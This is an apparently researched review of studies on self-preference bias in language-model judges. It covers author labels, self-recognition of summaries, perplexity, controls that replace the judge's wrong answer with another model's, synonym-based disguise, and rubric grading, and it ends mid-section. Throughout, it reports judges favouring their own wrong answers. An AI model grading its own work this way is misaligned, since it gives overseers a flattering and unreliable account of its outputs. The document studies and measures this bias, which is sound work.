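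A statement of authorship had little effect here, whereas the words "your own" had a clear effect on story constraints. This may be because a judge relies less on the label when it can check the work. The weaker effects on Reddit answers and logical fallacies fit this explanation. But the experiments used different models, labels and scales, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Deleting the label

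Deleting the author label removes its effect completely, including shifts that cancel out in an average, because the judge never sees it. That effect can be large. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. When two copies disagreed, Choi and colleagues measured how often a copy switched to the other's answer, minus how often it kept its own. For Qwen-32B on a general knowledge test, the difference was 0.608 when the prompt identified which answer was the copy's own and 0.024 when it didn't. The expected value is zero for identical copies that respond only to content. The difference doesn't measure whether the copies reached the right answer more often.

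Removing author labels also takes little work. A short script can give each file a random name, remove the author field and other metadata, and keep a separate list that matches the files to their authors. It should do this for every file. In Popov's first study, all three judges gave a document a lower average score with no name than with the name Sergey, so removing only some names would create a new bias. A model grading its own work should do so in a new conversation.

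Researchers can check whether labels have affected their results by grading the texts twice, once with the source shown and once without, as the UZH article advises. They should compare the scores for each text, not just the averages.

Deleting author labels doesn't change the writing. Popov's second study included gradings under the plain filename, and he used them to estimate self-preference after adjusting for each judge's severity and each writer's quality. Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than expected and GPT scored its own 0.34 higher, while Claude scored its own 0.28 lower. All three differences were larger than the average effect of AI names compared with human names. The selections of Chae and colleagues contained no prose and showed no clear self-preference on average, so the wording of the texts may explain the difference.

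## Do model judges favour their own answers when no name is shown?

Model judges can favour their own answers even when no names are shown. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight recent models each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients, then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. All eight judges favoured their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Showing the models' names on 200 of the questions reduced the gap by 0.09 places.

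A small part of the 1.22-place gap comes from the other judges' biases. A judge that moves its own answer up by $b$ places pushes each of the other seven answers down by $b/7$ on average. If all eight judges are equally biased, the gap is $\tfrac{8}{7}b$, so each judge raises its own answer by about 1.07 places.

That is a large effect in a list of eight, but the ranking alone isn't enough to identify its cause. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether judges recognize their own text, prefer familiar wording, or can't tell which answer is right. The cause matters because hiding who wrote each answer can't correct errors unrelated to authorship.

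### Models that recognize their own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) began the dispute with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model then read pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. The researchers asked it in one prompt which summary was better, and in a separate prompt which one it had written. For both prompts, they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

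GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two GPT models. Recognition was weaker when the models saw one summary at a time. In that setting, GPT-4's average estimate of the probability that it had written a summary was 4% for its own summaries and 20% for Llama 2's.

The models also preferred their own summaries, more strongly than the summaries' quality seemed to justify. In 300 comparisons for each pair of models, people chose GPT-4's summary 57% of the time over GPT-3.5's and 63% over Llama 2's. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries much more strongly than people did.

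Panickssery and colleagues then changed how well the models recognized their own text. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using summaries of 500 articles labelled with the correct answers. Both models became more than 90% accurate. The better a trained version was at recognizing its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was close to linear. Training on articles from one news source had the same effect on summaries of articles from another.

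Training does not appear to have improved the summaries, so better quality probably doesn't explain the stronger preference. When judges compared summaries from the trained and original versions, the trained versions scored 0.46 on average, slightly worse than even.

The experiment still doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference, so the link isn't specific to recognition training. Both could have a common cause, since a model might answer "which is better?" and "which is yours?" by picking the text that looks more familiar.

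### Models that prefer predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that familiarity is the cause. They measure it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of $N$ words or word-pieces $w_1,\dots,w_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

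A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by choosing words it considered likely.

One study grouped answer pairs from 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with a human vote, by the difference in the two answers' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the judge model. Four of six open judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, answers with the same perplexity difference won about as often whether or not the judge had written them. If judges were rewarding their own authorship, their answers should have won more often than equally predictable answers by other models.

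GPT-4 had the highest self-preference score of the eight judges tested, but Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain its perplexities, so they couldn't check whether it favoured text it found more predictable. One open judge, OpenAssistant's Pythia model, preferred predictable text and found its own text more predictable, yet had a slightly negative self-preference score.

The score is hard to interpret because an unbiased judge can also score high. It is the judge's rate of agreement with people when they prefer the judge's own answer, minus its rate of agreement when they prefer the other answer. For GPT-4, this was 94.5% minus 42.5%, or 52 points. But people had preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If one human vote in ten were a random mistake, most of the votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes. A perfect judge would then agree with only 22% of the votes against GPT-4 and almost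 all the votes for it, and would score about 78 points without any bias.

Awuni and colleagues' experiment with model families, described earlier, provides newer evidence for the familiarity explanation. No judge read its own text, yet adjusting for predictability removed 61% of the same-family preference. The remaining preference was still statistically significant, but Awuni and colleagues measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer, so a fuller measure might explain more of it.

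A judge can appear to favour its own model family because that family's answers are better. Awuni and colleagues also found that Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 16 percentage points more support than they gave other families' answers, while Yi judges showed no such gap, mostly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. When the researchers compared the support that different judges gave to the same family's answers, both Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

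### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

If a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether a judge is right to prefer its own work. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and a set of programming tasks with automatic tests (MBPP+). The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

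The two main measures use only the pairs with exactly one correct answer. Let $P$ be the pairs on which the judge picks its own answer, $R$ those on which its own answer is right, and $W$ those on which its own answer is wrong. Then

$$\text{legitimate self-preference} = \frac{|P\cap R|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{harmful self-preference} = \frac{|P\cap W|}{|W|}.$$

Chen, Wei and colleagues calculate each ratio separately for every opponent and then average the seven results.

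Legitimate and harmful self-preference can both be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs, and the judge picks it in 94 of those 95 and in four of the other five. In total, the judge picks its own answer 98 times, and that answer is right 94 times, so its legitimate self-preference is 96%. It picks its own answer in four of the five pairs where that answer is wrong, so its harmful self-preference is 80%.

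Qwen2.5-72B came close to this pattern on mathematics, but Llama 3.3 70B, another strong judge, picked its own wrong answers much less often:

| Judge | MATH500: legitimate | MATH500: harmful | MMLU: legitimate | MMLU: harmful | MBPP+: legitimate | MBPP+: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 86.2% | 84.1% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 34.3% | 88.8% | 73.4% | 81.0% | 44.1% |
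| Gemma 2 27B | 81.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 46.9% | 86.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 29.5% | 61.2% | 48.1% | 48.5% | 65.4% |

When strong models favoured their own answers, they were usually right. Models that solved more problems were better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tests. However, when their own answers were wrong, models that solved more mathematics problems and factual questions tended to pick them more often than weaker models did, though this trend was weaker for code.

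Qwen2.5-72B's 86% on MATH500 is based on very little data. It is the average of rates of 100% against five weaker models, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. The 100% rates probably come from only a few questions, because Qwen seldom fails a problem that a much smaller model solves. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced the test, they had only 20 cases for this judge.

### Gold judgments for questions without an answer key

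Open-ended questions need another standard. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the majority verdict of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as a "gold judgment". A judge's bias is the share of comparisons it awards to its own answers minus the share that the gold judgments award to them. In theory, this measures

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\right],$$

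where $\delta$ is the quality advantage of the judge's answer, $b$ is the judge's bias towards it, and $\sigma$ turns a gap into a probability of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Quality appears in both terms, so writing good answers doesn't by itself make a judge look biased.

Correcting for the gold judgments can change whether a model appears biased. Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B. It won 54.5% under the gold judgments, so by that standard it did not favour itself, although comparing its verdicts only with Llama's, which awarded Qwen 50.0%, suggests a slight bias. The gold judgments are a rough standard, since they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on 100 pairs.

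By this measure, small models were the most biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B awarded itself 41.7 percentage points more wins than it deserved, compared with 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. This seems to contradict the finding that harmful self-preference rises with ability, partly because the gold measure averages over all comparisons, including those the judge's own answer deserves to win. A strong model's answers deserve to win more often, so it has fewer chances to favour a worse answer.

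But the small model's score may not reflect favouritism. If its answers deserved to win 8% of comparisons and it chose winners at random, it would pick its own answers 50% of the time and appear to have a bias of 42 percentage points.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with someone else's

Roytburg and colleagues make this objection to the harmful self-preference measure too. The measure counts only questions on which the judge's own answer was worse, and those are often questions the judge finds difficult. A judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognize the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. A judge that chose between the two answers at random would show a harmful self-preference of 50%.

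Their control removes the judge's own answer and keeps the question:

1. Take a question $x$ on which the judge gave a worse answer than a reference model. Measure the probability $p_{\text{own}}(x)$ that the judge picks its own answer over the reference model's.
2. Find another model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference model's.
3. Put that model's answer in place of the judge's own and measure the probability $p_{\text{other}}(x)$ that the judge picks it.
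4. Subtract the second probability from the first:

$$\text{excess}(x)=p_{\text{own}}(x)-p_{\text{other}}(x).$$

If several other models also gave worse answers, Roytburg and colleagues average over them. They then average the excess over all the questions and test whether the result is above zero. A judge that chooses at random gets zero, because it picks each wrong answer half the time.

The control reverses the apparent effect of size in the Qwen models. The next table uses open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, with Llama 3.1 70B as the reference model. The last column gives the average excess in percentage points.

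| Judge | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model's choices were almost exactly what random guessing would produce. The larger models picked their own worse answers less often than the smallest model did, but they picked other models' worse answers even less often. That difference is better evidence of self-preference than the smallest model's results.

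Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, those of Panickssery and colleagues; Chen, Wei and colleagues; Chen, Wang and colleagues; and a fourth that had replaced words with synonyms to disguise authorship. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With the control, 26 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in their main table no longer showed statistically significant self-preference.

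The 89.6% matches the simple average of the percentage reductions for 50 of those combinations, leaving out the ones from Panickssery and colleagues' study. A reduction can exceed 100% if a judge favoured other models' wrong answers over its own, and in the average such cases offset others where much of the preference remained. Capping every reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so most of what the earlier measures had counted as self-preference was still ordinary error. But weak judges dominate the average, which makes it a poor guide to any particular strong judge.

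### The preference that survives

Judges differed greatly in how much excess remained. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is how often the judge picked its own wrong answer, and the second is the excess in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant excess.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% / +20.0* | 62.0% / +19.3* | 25.8% / +10.3* |
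| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1% / +12.4* | 67.6% / +17.1* | 15.3% / +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% / −3.8 | 65.4% / +23.3* | 38.7% / +9.0* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% / −4.7 | 35.5% / +0.3 | 29.6% / +1.0* |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.8% / −1.6 | 33.9% / −5.9 | 22.9% / 0.0 |

Roytburg and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time on MATH500. This figure is lower than 86% partly because they averaged probabilities instead of counting final verdicts. The model also picked other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time, so only about 20 points were specific to its own answers. On open-ended tests of translation and truthfulness, all six combinations of judge and task still showed a significant excess preference for the judge's own answers, ranging from 3.1 to 12.3 points.

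Even this excess might not depend on authorship. A judge that wrongly gets C on a multiple-choice question will tend to prefer any answer of C, so it will tend to favour its own answer over another model's wrong answer of B. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only wrong answers that reached the same result as the judge's own. Averaged over the three datasets in the table, the excess was then 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. How the answer was written or argued must also affect these judges' preferences.

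The control can also overcorrect, because two answers that are both worse than a third may not be equally bad. In the reproduction of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 points more often than their own. The summaries used in place of GPT-4's came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4 may have picked them more often because they were better, which could hide a preference for its own text. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their stand-ins generally had similar win rates, but that doesn't guarantee a fair match in each experiment.

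### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. It fell further with models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test with their control and concluded that the benefit was inconsistent. Both studies used the same five Llama and Qwen judges, so their averages can go side by side:

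| Dataset | Harmful: verdict only | Harmful: step by step | Harmful: long reasoning | Excess: verdict only | Excess: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% | +2.1 | +8.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% | +12.8 | +2.7 |
| MBPP+ | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% | +4.8 | +2.1 |

On MATH500, reasoning made the judges much less likely to pick their own wrong answers, yet the average excess rose. Reasoning helps a judge spot errors in general, but if it helps more with other models' errors than with the judge's own, the gap between the two error rates grows even as both fall. Asking for reasoning is still worthwhile for someone who only needs correct verdicts.

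The MMLU result is more favourable to reasoning than Roytburg and colleagues suggest. They write that self-preference rose with reasoning, and four of the five judges did pick their own wrong answers more often, but the excess fell for all five. The comparison is rough because the test with reasoning included many more cases, such as 887 instead of 145 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The long-reasoning results have a different weakness. Those judges were separately trained models that also wrote their own answers, so both the judge and the answers changed. Chen, Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for such models. Among three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the excess in wins they awarded themselves was 2.6 points for the ordinary version, 4.8 points for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 0.6 points for the reasoning model QwQ. The researchers asked for only a letter as the verdict,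 so the results reflect the effect of reasoning training more than the effect of reasoning about each pair.

### What hiding authorship could remove

The explanations predict different results from blind grading:

| Why the judge picks its own answer | Effect of deleting the name | Effect of disguising the wording |
|---|---|---|
| It recognizes the text as its own | None if it can still recognize the style | Removes the preference if the disguise works |
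| It finds the text predictable | None | Helps only if the new wording is less predictable to the judge |
| It would make the same mistake again | None | None if the mistake stays in the text |
| It can't tell which answer is right | None | None |

More than one of these can be true of the same judge. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B picked wrong answers by other models about 34% of the time, and its own wrong answers 20 points more often. A perfect disguise could remove at most those 20 points, and the judge would still pick the wrong answer about 34% of the time. Gemma 2 9B had no such excess on the three tests with answer keys, so a disguise should make no difference to its harmful self-preference.

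Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. With an "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. With a humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. This shows that style contributes to the bias, but not whether judges favour their own answers because they recognize them or because the wording is familiar. Rewriting makes a text both harder to recognize and less like what the judge would have written. The story constraints used by Chae and colleagues can't separate these explanations either, because selections without prose give a judge little to recognize and little familiar wording.

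To separate the effect of recognition from that of predictability, researchers could have a judge compare its own answer with another model's, using answers that are equally good and that the judge finds equally predictable. If the judge still preferred its own, that would point to recognition. Wataoka and colleagues made a similar comparison with judges from 2023 but did not match the answers for quality.

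Removing self-preference also won't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. In the example of 100 pairs, the judge picked its own answer in 94 of the 95 pairs where that answer was right and in four of the five where it was wrong, so 95 of its verdicts were correct. Suppose a disguise makes it pick its own wrong answer in only two of those five pairs, but also makes it reject four of its right answers instead of one. It would then get 91 plus 3, or 94, verdicts correct, so its accuracy would fall slightly even though its harmful self-preference had halved.

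The result changes if the judge's answers are right in only half the pairs. If it picked right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the disguise would raise its accuracy from about 59% to 78%. Disguising answers therefore helps most on subjects where the judge often answers wrongly but can still recognize a better answer that it didn't write.

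## Rewriting answers so that the judge cannot recognise its own

When a judge prefers its own answer with no name attached, the text is the only clue left, so an experimenter can try changing it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested two opposite changes. Swapping a few words in the judge's answer, so that it looked less like the judge's own work, made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers. Having the judge rewrite its rival's answer, so that both looked like its own, made judges more likely to pick them.

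### Questions about long stories

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles averaging 4,200 words. People set the correct answers. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) each answered 2,086 questions by choosing one of four options and giving a short reason. They then judged pairs of these answers, given the passage and the question.

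Feng (2025), in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, gives the example of a question about how a ship found its way through an alien cosmos in Alfred Coppel's story "The Starbusters". One answer is that the crew calculated the route, with a reason that mentions their efforts to plot a course. The other is that they sighted alien stars. If the judge wrote either answer, it is grading its own work.

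Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with one correct and one incorrect option. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and dropped any verdict that changed with the order, so every remaining verdict was either right or wrong. Different judges changed their verdicts on different pairs, so each judge's results cover a slightly different set.

The larger models answered and judged more accurately, but they also overrated their own answers, while the weaker models underrated theirs. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts gave its own answers a win rate of 73% against the other models, although its answers were right in 66% of the pairs.

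A seven-point gap is consistent with quite different levels of accuracy for DeepSeek-V3 as a judge. If it always picked its own answer when that answer was right, it must also have picked its own answer in 7 of every 34 pairs where that answer was wrong, and its accuracy would be 93%. If it picked only 90% of its own right answers, it must have picked 40% of its wrong ones to favour itself in the same 73% of pairs, and its accuracy would be about 80%. Mahbub and Feng therefore looked separately at the pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate than Llama 4 Scout overall but less accurate on those pairs.

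### Two synonyms

To investigate whether judges pick their own wrong answers because they recognize them, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge, in a separate prompt, which answer it had written. Across nearly 6,700 pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63. As with the link that Panickssery and colleagues found in news summaries, recognition and preference could have a common cause. If a judge still makes the mistake of treating the claim that the crew sighted alien stars as true, that mistake could lead it to choose the same answer when asked which is correct and when asked which it wrote.

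A better test is to interfere with recognition. Small changes to a text tend to disturb its predictability to a model more if that model wrote it, an idea Mahbub and Feng borrowed from software that detects machine-written text. They had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, choose two words in the judge's reason and replace them with synonyms, leaving out common function words and words from the question. They did not change the rival's answer.

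Self-recognition fell, especially for the stronger models, and all five judges became more accurate on pairs where their own answer was wrong. The appendix gives exact figures for four further judges:

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong: original | With synonyms | Self-recognition: original | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
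| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The gains are real but modest. Three of the four judges still picked their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The gains also don't closely match the drop in recognition. Mistral Small improved most, by 6.7 percentage points, although it had hardly ever identified its own answers before they were rewritten.

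Some of the improvement could come from excluding pairs where the judge's verdict flips with the answer order. Suppose a judge's own answer is wrong in 100 pairs. The judge picks its own answer in both orders on 60, picks the rival's in both orders on 20 and flips on 20, so its accuracy on the 80 consistent pairs is 25%. If the synonyms turn ten of the 60 wrong verdicts into flips, its accuracy rises to 20 out of 70, or 29%, with no more correct verdicts than before. That rise is about as large as most in the table. Counting only pairs with consistent verdicts both before and after the change would avoid the problem, but Mahbub and Feng don't say whether they did this.

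### Did the synonyms just make the answers worse?

A clumsy synonym could make any judge less likely to prefer an answer, whether or not the judge wrote it. To check for this, Mahbub and Feng also had each judge compare pairs written by two other models, with and without the synonyms. The same altered answers were therefore judged both by the model that wrote them and by other models. Every judge's preferences changed significantly more when the altered answer was its own.

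They also paid 30 people to compare 500 answers with their altered versions. Five people judged each pair without knowing which answer was the original, and the 2,500 verdicts showed no detectable difference in quality. Together, the two checks make it unlikely that lower quality in the altered answers explains most of the effect.

However, these results don't show that the judge had stopped recognizing its own work. A judge that simply likes predictable wording could produce the same pattern, because the synonyms make the answer less familiar to its author than to a third party.

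The third-party check is still useful for comparing disguises. Mahbub and Feng applied it to spelling mistakes, four synonyms instead of two, and an automatic rewriting tool called Tarot. They argue that a good disguise should affect the author much more than other judges, because a change that sways every judge has probably altered the answer's quality.

Swapping in two synonyms may disguise an answer less well from newer models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tests whether current models can name the author of a text. It finds that paraphrasing the whole text lowers their accuracy but does not fully remove the risk of identification, and that familiar authors remain easier to identify.

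### When the judge rewrites its rival's answer

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer while keeping its meaning. Self-recognition rose, and the judges picked their own wrong answers more often than they had with the original texts. If familiar style helps a judge's own answer, giving the rival's answer the same style should have removed that advantage.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the style is the same, the judge goes by shared belief and picks the answer it agrees with. The test bed makes this hard to avoid, because only one answer in each pair is correct and so the two always disagree. For example, if one answer says the crew calculated a route and the other says they sighted stars, rewording won't remove that difference. A judge that rereads the passage and reaches the same conclusion as before can tell which answer was its own.

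Shared belief explains why self-preference survived the paraphrase, but not why it grew. If the judge had favoured its own answer for both its style and its conclusion, removing the stylistic advantage should have reduced the preference. The rival's style may have led the judge to choose the rival's answer in some cases, or the paraphrase may have weakened the rival's argument because the judge was restating a case for a conclusion it had rejected. Showing the paraphrased pairs to third-party judges, as with the synonyms, would help distinguish these explanations.

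Rewriting had worked better for Chen, Wang and colleagues, but they had a third model restyle both answers and used open-ended requests, where two answers can differ without contradicting each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that the answers' content may contribute to the remaining bias.

### Crossing the answers with the reasons

Mahbub and Feng then put style and belief in conflict. The judge had to choose between the wrong option it had picked, now supported by a reason the rival wrote, and the rival's correct option, supported by a reason the judge wrote itself.

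The three stronger models became more likely to pick the correct option when it came with their own explanation. The two weaker ones became more likely to stay with their wrong option when it came with the rival's explanation. Mahbub and Feng take the first result as evidence that stronger models recognize and favour their own writing, even when it contradicts their original choice.

A simpler explanation for both results is that stronger models probably write better reasons. The correct option gets the better argument when DeepSeek-V3 argues for it and a weaker model argues for the wrong one, but the wrong option gets the better argument when the judge is the weaker model. A judge that chose the better argument, regardless of who wrote it, would behave just as these five did. Third-party verdicts on the same crossed pairs could test this too.

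### Restyled code

Rewritten programs can be checked more strictly, because a computer can confirm that they still do the same thing. Mahbub and Feng used Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B as judges, and chose MBPP+ programming tasks where the judge's own program was wrong and a program by one of six other models was right. Qwen3-Coder rewrote the code in a different style, for example by replacing a step-by-step loop with a single expression, but left the comments unchanged. The researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output no longer matched the original's on the tests.

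The table gives simple averages over the six rival models.

| Judge | Accuracy: original code | Restyled code | Self-recognition: original code | Restyled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 30% | 43% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 48% | 17% | 14% |

Accuracy rose or stayed the same against every rival, but some of these comparisons are tiny. Llama 3.3's rise from 66.7% to 83.3% against Llama 3.2 1B could mean five correct verdicts out of six instead of four. Its self-recognition in that comparison was 0% before and after the rewrite, so a loss of recognition can't explain the extra accuracy. Against Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1's self-recognition rose from 33% to 56% while its accuracy stayed at 22%.

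The tests show that a wrong program stayed wrong after restyling, but they don't show whether its mistake was as easy to see as before. The new structure might make a bug more obvious to any reader. Judging the restyled programs with a model that hadn't written them would show how much of the gain depends on authorship.

### Does the judge become more accurate overall?

All these gains come from pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong. Someone using a judge doesn't know in advance which pairs those are, so they have to weigh the gains against any pairs where the judge now rejects its own right answer.

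In an invented example, a judge compares 100 of its own answers with a rival's, and 66 of its answers are right. Rewriting the answers to hide who wrote them lowers how often the judge picks its own from 90% to 86% when its answer is right, and from 50% to 42% when it is wrong.

| | Correct verdicts when its own answer is right (66 pairs) | Correct verdicts when its own answer is wrong (34 pairs) | Total correct | Times it picks its own answer |
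|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 59.4 | 17.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Disguised answers | 56.8 | 19.7 | 76.5 | 71.0 |

By the usual measures, the disguise works well. Harmful self-preference falls by eight points, and the judge now overrates its win rate by 5 points instead of 10. Yet its total accuracy hardly moves. If $a$ is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is right, $g$ its gain in accuracy on the other pairs and $\ell$ its loss on these, the disguise raises total accuracy only when

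$$\frac{g}{\ell} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

With $a$ at 66%, the gain has to be nearly twice the loss. In the example it is exactly twice.

Mahbub and Feng's discussion of limitations describes the effect on pairs where the judge's own answer is right as unexplored, but their appendix reports the change in accuracy over all pairs for the synonyms:

| Judge | Change in overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.35 |
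| Kimi K2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80 |

Six of the nine judges improved, but for several judges the synonyms did not preserve legitimate self-preference, contrary to Mahbub and Feng's conclusion. GLM-4.5-Air gained 3.4 points on pairs where its own answer was wrong but almost nothing overall, much like the invented judge, so it must have rejected more of its own correct answers. Mistral Small gained the most on pairs where its own answer was wrong but became slightly less accurate overall.

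DeepSeek-V3 did worst, although it was the paper's main example of the problem because it strongly preferred its own wrong answers. The appendix calls the figures only a "percentage change". If they are percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3's own answer was right in 66% of these pairs, its accuracy on that 66% must have fallen by more than four points.

Making a judge pick its own answer less often can't improve its verdicts on pairs where that answer is right. Again taking the figures as points, Kimi K2 gained 2.3 overall and 3.3 on pairs where its own answer was wrong. Its accuracy must therefore also have risen on pairs where its answer was right, unless its answers were wrong in at least 70% of all pairs. Something besides weaker self-preference was probably affecting the verdicts, such as a change in which pairs flipped and dropped out.

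Later work on the same questions raises a similar doubt about the small judges. With their control, Roytburg and colleagues found no excess self-preference for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, and the measured bias for Llama 4 Scout fell from 35.3% to 6.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, the judge whose accuracy improved most with the synonyms, therefore had no measurable excess self-preference for them to remove. The control did not include DeepSeek-V3, so it is unclear how much that model's preference for its own wrong answers depended on having written them.

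## Pass-or-fail criteria and panels of judges as a check on self-preference

Disguising an answer changes the text that the judge is supposed to grade, but two other remedies for self-preference change only the grading. The experimenter can split a grade into pass-or-fail criteria, such as "the reply contains no commas", which leave less room for a judge's general preference for its own work. The experimenter can also replace the single judge with a panel, so that a model's grade of its own answer is one vote among several. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested both in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

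### Twelve judges and three benchmarks

The 12 judges came from five families: three Gemma 3 models, two Llama 4 models, three Qwen 3 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model answered the questions in three benchmarks and then graded the answers of all 12:

- **IFEval** has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as the one about commas.
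- **LiveCodeBench** has programming problems. Pombal and colleagues used 177 of them, with 5,685 tests. Each test is a criterion, and the judge has to decide whether the code would pass it.
- **HealthBench** has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Many are matters of opinion, and no program can check them.

A failure here means a criterion that an answer does not meet. Let $f_{\text{own}}$ be the share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes, and $f_{\text{unrelated}}$ the average of the same share over models outside its family. The self-preference ratio is

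$$R=\frac{f_{\text{own}}}{f_{\text{unrelated}}}.$$

The numerator resembles harmful self-preference, and the denominator adjusts for judges that are lenient in general. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were only slightly above it, and Pombal and colleagues found only two statistically significant. GPT-5's 1.47, the highest, rests on seven wrong passes among 32 failures. The ratios on LiveCodeBench varied far more:

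| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

### How the most accurate judge can have the highest ratio

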